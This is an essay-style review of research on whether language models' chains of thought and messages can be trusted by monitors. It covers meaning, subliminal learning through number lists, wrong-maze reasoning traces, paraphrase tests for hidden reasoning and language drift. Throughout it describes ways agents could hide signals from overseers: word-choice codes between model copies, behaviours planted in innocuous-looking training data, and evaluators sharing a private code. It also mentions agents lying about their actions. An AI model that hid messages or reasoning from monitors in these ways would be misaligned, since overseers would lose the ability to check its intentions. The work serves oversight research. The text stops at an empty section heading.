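Korbak and colleagues expect models to stay close to ordinary usage because they first learn language from human text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, of Google DeepMind, explain that a model predicts people's writing better if it uses words roughly as they do. They would trust a text more if training directly rewarded the model for imitating human writing or pleasing human readers, and less if training also rewarded other things. They therefore rank an ordinary chatbot's chain of thought as the most readable. A reasoning model's ranks lower because training also rewards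 it for leading to correct answers, and activations rank last because nobody trains them to resemble language. The three researchers think that training for correct answers has so far shaped the text less than imitation has, but that much more of it could change this.

They don't regard the argument as a guarantee. When people write up an experiment, for example, the text depends on the laws of physics as well as on what the writers understood, so a model could in principle learn something from it that no human reader knows. They expect such effects to be small.

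The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) suggests a different reason for models to stay close to ordinary language. He argues in *Language and Thought* that language is a good medium for reasoning because it leaves so much out. The text of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, not much more than a very low-quality 30-second video call. A description in words keeps the facts people care about and drops most of the rest, which makes it feasible to draw conclusions. If that is right, a model that learns to get correct answers can use the categories in our words and has little to gain from rearranging them.

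### Tokens as stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) are less willing to assume that a model's words mean what they seem to mean. They distinguish reasoning tokens, the symbols a model writes and then uses to reach an answer, from reasoning text, what an English reader understands those symbols to mean.

They ask us to imagine a room with a problem written on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, our memory resets to what it was when we walked in. Each time, we can read the board and add one word. We would write whatever would help us carry on, perhaps after doing several steps in our heads, and we might use abbreviations only we would understand. A visitor could easily misunderstand what we wrote.

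A language model works under similar conditions. If Sₖ is the text after k steps and M is the model, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Since the model could recompute its earlier activations from the text, the text is all that has to last from one step to the next. Computer scientists call the information that a process needs in order to continue its state. A state doesn't have to record how the process got there, and different computations can arrive at the same one.

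Their main example is a program for the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems. It begins with C₀ = 1, and each later number depends on all the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

To find the sixth number, the program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs the first five to get the last, but nobody could learn the formula just by reading them. A different program might work out two numbers at a time and write only the second, which would give 1, 5, 42. Another might add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 from everything it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtract 10 from the last number and report 42.

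The program that skips numbers has a coverage problem because it leaves out some of the steps. The program that adds 10 writes down every number, but a reader would misread all of them. It resembles the negated task list, and its translation function is just as simple.

Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise be a code for something else. This is possible, but the Catalan example shows only that text can be useful to a system without having its ordinary meaning, not that language models work this way. The program that adds 10 does extra arithmetic at every step without any benefit. Levy and colleagues leave open the possibility that learning from human text pushes models towards ordinary meanings, since an elaborate code would either go against what the model has learned or require more computation.

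The program also has to stop using its code when it gives the answer, because the user expects 42. Anyone who sees 52 in the working and 42 in the answer has a clue to the code. Similarly, whenever a model answers a question or runs a command, an overseer can check its chain of thought against the result.

A harder problem, which Levy and colleagues also raise, is that tokens meant to explain the model's reasoning must also help it continue the computation. The best notes for that may be repetitive or obscure. If we make the model write a tidy narrative instead, it may leave out something the computation requires.

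### An octopus, a stamp and a man called Peano

Linguists and philosophers have also asked whether a language model's words mean anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. An overseer has a narrower interest in whether the words help predict what the model will do, and only some of the philosophical arguments bear on that question.

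Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. The relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where i is what a speaker uses the expression e to convey. If e is "Open the window!", then i might be the speaker's wish for the listener to open a particular window. Understanding e means recovering i. Bender and Koller argue that a system can't learn this relation from linguistic form alone, because the training data contains only the expressions and not the intents.

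Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people, A and B, who live on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. But when a bear chases A, who asks for help making a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it generated the unhelpful response "You're not going to get away with this!"

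Language models have improved a great deal since then. They also fall partly outside Bender and Koller's argument, which applies only to training on form alone. Bender and Koller accept, for example, that a model might learn something about the meaning of code if the code came with tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. Developers now reward models for completing tasks and for giving answers people like, so training includes more than form.

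A monitor doesn't need to know whether the octopus has communicative intents, but it matters that the reply "Cool idea, great job!" didn't show what the octopus knew about catapults. A took it as an informed opinion because people who write such things usually have one. Bender and Koller argue that A supplied the meaning. Someone reading a chain of thought can do the same.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further and argues that every expression needs a speaker's intentions or other attitudes to settle how we should interpret it. Even if that is true, a monitor can still use a model's words as evidence, just as a smoke alarm's noise is good evidence of a fire although the alarm has no intentions.

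Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply to Bender and Koller that meaning comes mostly from how concepts relate to one another. We know what a postage stamp is without having considered stamps that are made of clear glass or exist only online. We know that people pay for a stamp and put it on a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards came along, we knew immediately that we could buy stamps with them. Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but it has other parts. A model can learn these relations from text because human concepts produced the text, much as we can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

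This account of meaning matters for prediction. A monitor that reads "I'll delete the backups" infers that nobody will be able to restore files from them. If "delete" and "backups" have the same relations to other concepts in the model as they do for the monitor, the model will also infer this and act on it.

However, Piantadosi and Hill also argue that we can't determine what a system means from its architecture, its training data or what its training rewarded. We have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. This counts against recovering a translation function from a model's design, and it makes the argument from learning on human text suggestive at best. They accept success at tasks that depend on relations between concepts as partial evidence, and an overseer can observe that success without looking inside the model.

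Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider how words connect to things in the world. If ants happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, they haven't mentioned anybody. If Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence to a friend, he has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved it. Even if all Luke knows about Peano comes from one false sentence he read, his word still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself.

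The text that models learn from has the same history, so a model's words may refer too, provided that the model counts as a member of the community. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled whether it does. A model may lack even the implicit intention to use words as others do, which we readily attribute to small children.

Reference is so easy to achieve that a monitor learns very little from knowing that a model's words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, about people who can't tell an elm from a beech. Their word "beech" still refers to beeches, but if we ask them to cut down the beeches, they may cut down the elms. In the same way, a model's phrase "the test database" could refer to the test database while the model deletes the live one. A monitor needs to know which database the model will treat as the test database.

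### Working out meaning from behaviour

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit part" would fit just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one. Quine concluded that there is no uniquely correct translation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes him as holding that two expressions are alike in meaning only so far as people's dispositions to speak settle the matter. *Concept Alignment* (2024) applies this to systems like ChatGPT and argues that fluent conversation doesn't establish mutual understanding, which needs a shared structure of concepts.

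Quine's example isn't a problem for a monitor, because a model that planned to catch undetached rabbit parts would set the same traps as one that planned to catch rabbits. If two translations predict the same actions in every situation, we can use either. The danger is when they fit everything we have seen the model do but predict different actions later, as the two meanings of "approved" would when a new supplier sends an invoice.

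Quine's student Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together from behaviour. An overseer can face the same problem when an agent writes "I won't email the client" and then emails the client. The agent might use "won't" to mean "will", it might have mistaken the client's address for a colleague's, or it might have been lying. All three explanations fit what happened, but they lead to different predictions about what the agent will do next time.

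Davidson relied on a principle of charity, by which an interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly rational and mostly right. If the agent uses "won't" normally everywhere else, charity counts against the idea that the word has an odd meaning here, but it doesn't rule out a lie, because a liar can be rational.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts Davidson with David Lewis, who let the interpreter use all the physical facts about a person. For an AI system, Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts, including the weights, the activations and the system's history. Developers have almost all of these facts for their own models, while nobody has the equivalent for a human brain.

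Chalmers wants to find out what a system believes and what its goals are, and argues that a list of active concepts isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even with the whole sentence, we would need to know whether it was a goal, a belief or a supposition. His ideal is a thought log that records each thought and its type as the system runs. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the goal of making that move.

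This comes closest to a monitor's job, because we usually predict what people will do from what they want and believe. Chalmers avoids the question of whether models have minds by using a looser notion of goals and representations, which even a thermostat can have. He also suggests that we can often ignore how a system's words connect to the outside world. It may be enough to know that the system is thinking about "the clear liquid around here", without deciding whether its word refers to H₂O. This is another reason to give reference little weight in monitoring.

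A chain of thought resembles a thought log because it is written in sentences, but Chalmers thinks it is often inaccurate and probably leaves out important beliefs and goals. He expects proper thought logging to take decades.

### Four ways to depart from human use

For a monitor's purposes, a model uses words as people do if the predictions we would make from their ordinary meaning turn out about as well as they would for a competent and sincere person. Suppose the agent that pays invoices writes "I'll wait for approval". Our prediction that it will wait could go wrong in four ways:

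1. A word has another meaning. The agent counts a request that nobody has answered as approval.
2. The text does no work. The agent would have paid at the same moment whatever it wrote.
3. The text carries something beyond its meaning. By writing "I'll" rather than "I will", the agent signals to another copy of itself to make the payment.
4. Usage changes over time. The agent used to wait for a manager, but after further training that rewarded fast payment, it accepts any automatic confirmation.

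Text that has no effect on what a model does contradicts premise 3 of the argument, that what models write is connected to what they do. The other cases cast doubt on premise 2, that the text means roughly the same thing to models as it does to us.

They also call for different tests. If the agent means something else by "approval", we can learn what by watching what it waits for, and then read its text with the right translation. Replacing "approval" with "sign-off" may not reveal the difference, since the agent could understand both in the same odd way. If we suspect that the text doesn't affect what the agent does, we can use Lanham's editing test and change the sentence to "I'll pay now".

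Text can also help a model even when the meaning of the words contributes nothing. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that models can do better when researchers add the same irrelevant tokens to every question. A signal hidden in the choice between "I'll" and "I will" should disappear if someone rewords the message before another copy of the model reads it. Because language drift could make a correct translation wrong, overseers would have to repeat all of these tests after further training.

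## When text affects a model in ways its meaning does not explain

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described glitch tokens, which were early evidence that text could affect a model in ways its meaning doesn't explain. When people asked some models of the GPT-3 generation to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, the models wrote "distribute" instead. The probable cause was that the username appeared often in the text developers used to build the list of tokens, so it got its own token, but hardly ever in the text they used to train the model. Later models don't have these particular faults.

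A glitch token is a string the model never learned to use, so we can learn little from it about the words the model did learn. It matters more to an overseer whether ordinary words can have effects that people wouldn't expect.

### Asking for a "lack" answer

Text can have at least small effects on a model that its meaning does not explain. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They added a made-up token to the vocabulary and froze the rest of the model, so training could change only that token's vector. To make the new word, here called "blick", mean "single-sentence", they trained its vector on 2,100 examples in which a question ended with "Give me a blick answer" and the reply was about one sentence long. After training, the model followed this instruction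 almost perfectly.

They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, and its list included "absence", "no" and "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" instead, without the new word in the prompt, its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the 1.2 sentences in the training examples. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in this style, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." Asking for "a lack answer" also shortened the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had not been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

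Hewitt and colleagues use "machine-only synonyms" to mean words that seem unrelated to people but have similar effects on models. An obvious word choice can also have little effect. In the same kind of test, asking for a "lengthy" answer closed only 13% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the long ones in the training examples, although the trained word closed only 36%.

Some of the odd synonyms may reflect what was left of the word that training started from. To train a word for short answers, the researchers started with the vector for "accurate", and the model then produced the synonyms "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For a word that caused wrong answers, they started with "single", and the model produced "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". But this doesn't explain why the synonyms worked. Someone who wants an "exact" answer might well want a brief one, though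 few people would guess that asking for an "identical" answer closes 57% of the gap to a short one. The form of the request can't be the whole cause either, because asking for a "record" answer didn't shorten the replies.

The best reply to the worry is that, in the same experiments, most of what the new words did could be put into plain English. The researchers asked Gemma a dozen questions about each new word, and had a Gemini model turn the answers into a paragraph of instructions. Across seven concepts, these paragraphs closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the trained words themselves and 25% for the most common one-word synonyms. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find a translation function, though the concepts were simple ones, such as flattery or refusing to answer.

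These results concern how a model responds to a word in its prompt. They don't show that models write "lack" in their own notes when they mean "short". If one agent did ask another for "a lack answer", a monitor would probably notice the strange phrase but be unable to predict its effect.

### Nonsense that models can read

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, went looking for whole passages that people can't follow and models can. They began with a sentence S, shuffled its words and inserted some exclamation marks. A program then changed one token at a time, looking for the string x that maximised

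log P(S | x)

summed over two models and several ways of asking. Here P(S | x) is the probability that a model asked to restore the original sentence from x would write S. In the result for "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week", a few of the original words survive among brackets, fragments of code and bits of German.

To find out whether other models could use such strings, the researchers asked ordinary English questions about them. One set of passages described things that don't exist, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Another contained 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems. Five models that had played no part in the search, including GPT-4o, answered correctly at these average rates:

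| What the model read | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
| The string the program found | 80% | 54% |

The gain over shuffled words shows that the search found something useful that carries over to models from other companies. But much of the meaning is still in the remaining English words. When Duan and colleagues deleted tokens one by one, the tokens that affected the model most tended to come from the original sentence. They also found signs inside the network that the model was putting the scrambled words back in order. When they searched without the original words, performance was much worse. A patient person might recover a good deal from the same strings, though more slowly.

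So the models seem to be very good at reading damaged English, which is different from having a language of their own. They also improved with practice. Models trained on such strings answered 31.8% of a harder set of garbled arithmetic problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the normal versions. Models that exchange compressed or careless text for a long time might therefore come to understand it better than their overseers do. However, nobody in this experiment saw a model write such a string. A program had to search for each one, which took a lot of computation.

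### Working from the wrong maze

Text can also help a model when its meaning has nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small transformers to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, a task for which a program can check every line of the working. The models had about 380 million weights and a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, and they were trained from scratch, so they had never seen English.

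The working came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell n that it considers, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It always explores the cell with the lowest f next. Suppose the start is at (1, 1) and the goal at (4, 5). The cell (2, 1) is one step from the start and 2 + 4 = 6 from the goal, so f is 7, and the written working contains a line that gives the cell's coordinates, the 1 and the 6. A checker can replay these lines and reject the whole trace if one of them breaks the rules, for example by entering a wall.

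Some models trained on mazes with the correct path and no working. Others also got the correct A* trace. A third group got a trace from a different maze, chosen at random, followed by the correct path for the maze in the question. Each model trained on 500,000 examples. The table gives the share of new mazes they solved:

| Mazes in training | Working in training | Mazes without loops | Cave-like maps |
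|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | From the right maze | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | From the right maze | 40.8% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | From another maze | 45.8% | 95.4% |

Models trained on the wrong traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and sometimes much better. Because the pairing was random, a training trace contained no information about its maze, so something else must have caused the rise from 10.0% to 83.3%. The extra tokens may have given the model more room to compute, or the regular format may have made training easier. Valmeekam and colleagues lean towards consistency as the explanation, because accuracy dipped when they mixed right and wrong traces and recovered when nearly all the traces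 were wrong.

Wrong traces surprisingly worked better than correct ones, possibly because correct traces are harder to write. To continue a correct trace, the model has to keep track of the maze over thousands of tokens. In mazes with random walls, the first mistake was a formatting error in 31% of the correct-trace models' outputs, compared with 4% for the wrong-trace models. A model that loses track of the maze partway through its trace may never reach the answer.

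Even models that learned from correct traces didn't always depend on them. On loop-free mazes like the ones in training, 97.7% of their correct paths came after a valid trace. In a separate test with smaller training sets, the share was 51.8% on the longest problems. For the models trained on maps with random walls, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final path raised accuracy on new maps of the same type from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

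### Must the working mean anything?

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) conclude from results like these that the tokens a model writes before its answer are there to help the model and need not mean anything to the person reading. If the tokens read like human reasoning, that may be because the training data did. They leave open that the text can be meaningful, but argue that nobody should rely on it, especially as developers train models more and more on whether the final answer is right. Their position is close to that of *State over Tokens*, but their argument rests more on experiments than on thought experiments.

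There is also some evidence from models that had already learned English. In one study, researchers trained existing Llama and Qwen models on questions that could be broken into checkable parts. Models trained on incorrect working followed by correct answers did better than those trained on correct working. In another study, the long, rambling traces of DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training other models, but raters found them the hardest to follow. A third study found that people who couldn't check an answer themselves trusted it more after seeing the model's working, even if the answer was wrong.

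*Shape of Thought* offers a milder explanation for why incorrect traces can be good training material. Incorrect traces written by a model are often only partly wrong, so the learning model can still learn from the valid steps, and their style is closer to what it would write anyway. Style does seem to matter, since human-written solutions became more useful for training after a language model reworded them. These two reasons could explain a good deal of the results on arithmetic or question answering. They fit the maze results less well, because a trace from another maze may be a valid search of that maze but not of the one the model is given.

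The maze models are an unusual test of whether a model uses words as we do, because they hadn't been trained on human text and their tokens had no ordinary meaning to depart from. The researchers also built the mismatch between working and problem into the training data, whereas a reasoning model mostly learns from working that it wrote about the problem it was solving. The experiment shows that better answers alone don't prove that the working is meaningful, but it doesn't measure how often a large model's working is meaningless.

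Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on a huge amount of text, using traces written in English sentences. They consider the results largely consistent with their others, because the model trained on wrong traces solved 98.0% of loop-free mazes, up from 1.3% before this training. But a model trained on paths alone, without traces, solved 99.7%. Wrong traces beat no traces on only one of five types of maze, by half a percentage point. Correct traces raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3% on mazes with long corridors, and every correct answer there came after a valid trace.

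The meaning of the traces seems to have mattered here. But correct traces lowered accuracy on cave-like maps from 61.5% to 53.4%, and the researchers suspect that Qwen may have seen maze problems before. Still, this result is more relevant to large models that learned from human text than the results from the 380-million-weight models are, and it suggests the opposite.

Kambhampati and colleagues would rather have people check a model's solutions than read its chain of thought. That is good advice when a program can check the solutions, as with mazes and much of mathematics. But nobody has a program that can tell whether an agent is about to deceive its user, which is why people want to read the chain of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues' standard for a valid trace is also stricter than monitoring requires. One illegal step invalidates a whole A* trace, but a chain of thought with several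 bad steps can still reveal that the model intends to cheat.

They also make an exception, relevant to Hroššo's proposal, for tool calls such as a command to run a program, because these must mean something outside the model to have any effect. A message to a different model falls between a trace and a tool call. The recipient has to be able to use it, so it can't be as uninformative as a trace from the wrong maze, but the recipient isn't a person and may respond to more than the plain meaning.

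### A fondness for cats, passed on in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers and the punctuation between them. The researchers then train a "student" model, which never sees the instruction, on what is left, typically about 10,000 examples. After training, the student is more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, sometimes with a reply like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

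The numbers can affect a model's preferences even though a person reading them would learn nothing about cats. This is partly because a model uses the same weights for everything, so a change that makes "cat" more likely also slightly shifts the probabilities of unrelated tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a case in which raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087", and putting "087" in the prompt could make the model favour owls. It also cites evidence that most of the effect comes from the rare points in a sequence where teacher models with different preferences would have written different numbers.

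Why should the student move towards the teacher, though, and not in some random direction? Cloud and colleagues' answer depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Suppose both start at θ, and giving the teacher its preference amounts to changing its weights by a small amount d. On any input, this changes its output by about Jd, where J is a matrix that says how much each weight affects each part of the output. The student now takes a small training step to make its own output more like the teacher's. That step changes its weights by

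s = ηJᵀJd

where η is a small positive number. The direction of this change compared with the teacher's is

s · d = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and generally moves towards it, whatever the input is about, even if it is only numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix is different too, and the guarantee no longer holds. The result guarantees only that the overall movement isn't in the opposite direction, not that a particular preference will transfer. It also applies to a student that copies the teacher's probabilities, which a set of sampled numbers only approximates.

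Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started independently, which suggested that a shared start was necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this more thoroughly with Pythia, a family of small open models for which researchers have trained several versions from different starting weights or with the training data in a different order. They compared each student with control students that had trained on numbers from a teacher with no added preference. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the target animal was stronger than in any of the controls, and how much probability those students had typically gained:

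| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in another order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is well above chance, so a shared start isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much larger. Some of the effect may survive without one because the signal can be quite crude. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones in which each number appeared about as often as it did in the teacher's. Pythia students kept between 40% and 92% of the effect, and students from OLMo, another family of open models, kept between 5% and 36%. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect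 in larger models trained to follow instructions, so order seems to matter more in those models.

These are small models with a preference for bears or elephants, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after enough training to damage the student's general language ability. Tang and colleagues mention two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary prose that had been filtered. A filter can miss more meaning in prose than in numbers, so it is less clear how much of that transfer was subliminal.

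Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They attribute it to LoRA, a common training method that saves computing resources by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaving its original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized and vanished when training could change all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. A Qwen student that had acquired a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt included the standard introduction used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The rate before training was 8.9%.

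"Artifact" is probably too strong a word. Tang and colleagues saw transfer when they trained all of a model's weights, and so does *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which also reports that the effect can transfer specific multi-word phrases. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) does find that the effect is usually absent when training can change all the weights freely, but also that it appears when something limits how far the weights can move, and that more data strengthens it. Developers often limit training this way to save money or to avoid damaging what a model has already learned, so the conditions for transfer may be fairly common.

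For an overseer, the main limitation of this effect is that the student has to train on the text. An agent that only reads a message doesn't change its weights, so the most it can get is something like the nudge from "087" to owls. The danger is greater when developers train one model on another's output, which is common. People could also deliberately use such effects to plant a behaviour in data that looks harmless.

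### Rewording a model's reasoning

Subliminal learning shows that text can carry something beyond its meaning, but not that models use this when they reason. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Fabien Roger, by then at Anthropic, tested whether they do by paraphrasing the reasoning, which changes its wording but keeps its meaning.

Roger took 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning written by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then took Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the version from before it learned to reason at length, and trained one copy on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies scored almost the same on the MATH problems. With weaker base models, both scores were much lower, but training on the paraphrases again worked about as well as training on the originals.

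He also trained models to give the answer with no working, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, and both did badly. Counting provides many tokens in a perfectly consistent pattern, so neither extra tokens nor consistency can explain the working's effect. On these problems, unlike the mazes, a large model that had learned from human text needed working that was about the problem.

There are several ways in which the test could miss hidden reasoning:

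- The paraphrases might preserve it. If the rewording always turned one pattern into another in the same way, a model could learn the new pattern. Roger replied that the paraphrases varied at random and were also more uniform in style than the originals, so much of any such pattern should be gone.
- The copies might have failed to learn it. If 10,000 examples were too few to pick up a subtle code, the two copies would score the same whether or not the original model used one. But the copy that learned from the originals did nearly as well as the model that wrote them, which leaves little for a code to explain.
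- The code might be in the meaning. Rewording wouldn't help if the model's choice of which step to mention stood for something else. Roger worried about this more, but guessed that it was as rare as the other kind.
- The task might not call for it. A commenter pointed out that a model has little reason to compress its reasoning unless training penalises length. Roger had given the model a generous allowance, and agreed that a tighter one would be worth trying.

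A more direct test would be to reword each paragraph as the model writes it, so that the model continues from the paraphrase instead of its own wording. Roger tried this briefly and performance dropped. But asking the model to divide its reasoning into labelled blocks, with no rewording, lowered its MATH score by about 7 percentage points. Because the unfamiliar format alone hurt performance, the drop from paraphrasing is only weak evidence about hidden reasoning.

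In the discussion that followed, Roger put a rough limit on how much hidden reasoning there could be. Suppose the paraphrases destroyed at least a fifth of whatever the wording was secretly contributing. Then the full contribution is at most five times the loss in accuracy:

hidden contribution ≤ observed loss ÷ 0.2

The observed loss was a little under 1.5 points. If that was at least a fifth of the hidden benefit, the hidden benefit was at most about 7 points. The written reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points, so most of its benefit came from what people can read. The fifth is a guess, however, and Roger noted that if a small amount of visible reasoning is enough for most of the gain, the rest of the text could have a larger hidden effect than this estimate. He also said that a loss of 5 points in a future model would worry him a great deal, since the hidden benefit could then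 be 25 points by the same calculation.

### How small is a hidden message?

Hroššo first answered the objection by arguing that a hidden message has to be small compared with the text that carries it. Roger's result supports this for reasoning. Solving a hard problem takes many intermediate results, and if Claude had been storing a large share of them in its choice of words, rewording should have hurt its performance more. The test covers one early version of one model, on mathematics, in 2025, but it is still decent evidence against the idea that models naturally turn English into a dense private code because English is inefficient.

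Subliminal learning also fits the claim about size, but it shows why size is a poor measure of danger. Suppose each of 10,000 training examples contains five three-digit numbers. Each number has 1,000 possible values, or about 10 bits, so the whole set can hold at most 500,000 bits. Picking one favourite animal out of 100 takes fewer than 7 bits. The hidden preference takes up a tiny fraction of what the numbers can hold, but it can change how the student model answers in conversations that have nothing to do with numbers.

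So few bits can do this because the student already knows about cats. The numbers only have to push the model towards something its weights can already produce, so they don't need to describe cats. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a related result for activations. A student that copied 500 randomly selected numbers from its teacher's activations acquired nearly all of the teacher's bias, and the effect largely disappeared only when the student copied a single number. Similarly, a message wouldn't have to teach a model how to deceive people if the model had already learned how.

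This also weakens Hroššo's argument that one specialist would have trouble teaching another a secret code. The argument assumes that the two start out unrelated, but developers would probably make both from the same general model, because training each from scratch is expensive. The specialists would then share a starting model, which is what makes subliminal learning strong, and neither would need to teach the other a code.

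Building the specialists from different base models and not training them on each other's messages would reduce this risk. Rewording each message in transit would also help, though not against a code carried by the message's meaning. None of these measures removes the risk completely. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, students that shared neither starting weights nor data order with their teacher typically gained less than one point, but the largest gain was 61 points.

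## How training can change the language models write

A model's language can change even if nobody deliberately trains it to use a code. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text that people wrote, which keeps its language close to human usage. Later, developers often reward only the result, so training doesn't correct the wording as long as the answer is right. This can lead to language drift, a change in the words a model uses or in what it uses them to mean.

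### Rewards that ignore the wording

Suppose developers train a model on arithmetic and reward it only for the right final answer. Call the question x, the working z and the right answer y. The expected reward is the probability of reaching y, added up over everything the model might write on the way:

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Here π(z | x) is the probability that the model writes the working z, and π(y | x, z) is the probability that it then answers y. Neither depends on whether a person can read z. If x asks for the total cost of three $4 notebooks and a $2 pen, the model can write "The notebooks cost $12, so the total is $14", write "nb12+2→14", or call the notebooks "pens" throughout. All three earn the same reward if the model then answers 14.

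Training can change a model's wording by chance, because it makes all of a successful attempt more likely, including words that didn't contribute to the success. If a model happens to write "vantage" in several correct solutions, it may start to write it everywhere. Developers also often penalise long reasoning because every token takes time and money, and this penalty favours abbreviations.

Human languages drift too, but more slowly. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* gives the example of the Old English word "gesælig", which meant something like "blessed" and took about a thousand years to become "silly". Children had to understand their parents at every stage, which slowed the change, whereas a chain of thought only has to make sense to the model that writes it.

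A commenter on Lanham's 2022 proposal for externalised reasoning oversight predicted that a model's reasoning would drift away from human language if developers trained it on whether its conclusions were correct. The model would tend to put more information into each token than people do, and it might express things people don't normally say, such as vague statistical associations. Penalising any departure from human language might only preserve the appearance of human reasoning.

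### Drexler's division between plans and discussions

In 2023 the researcher Eric Drexler heard a similar objection, that AIs sending each other messages in human language would come to encode things their readers miss. Drexler's *Role Architectures* had proposed dividing large projects among models with narrow jobs. Some would propose plans, others would evaluate them, and people would choose. Drexler wanted researchers to focus on understanding what such a system reads, writes and communicates. Two ways to make that possible were natural language and vectors designed to be explainable.

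Drexler agreed that using human language doesn't guarantee that people will understand it, but thought understanding mattered more for plans than for the discussions that produce them. Even human designers need more than natural language. A plan has to call for concrete actions, which makes it readable to some extent, and evaluators can favour plans whose explanations remain convincing under scrutiny. Drexler expected that AI systems could learn to explain each other's messages, whether in words or vectors, but thought it unwise to rely on this.

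This answer works well when people can judge a plan by its contents. For example, an engineer can check the loads on a bridge without knowing how the designers talked about it. This answer works less well when a harmful choice looks ordinary. If a plan names one of five adequate suppliers, nothing in the plan shows that the models picked that supplier for a bad reason. The evaluators must also be independent, because they may approve a bad plan if they share a private code with the models that proposed it.

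### Drift in small models

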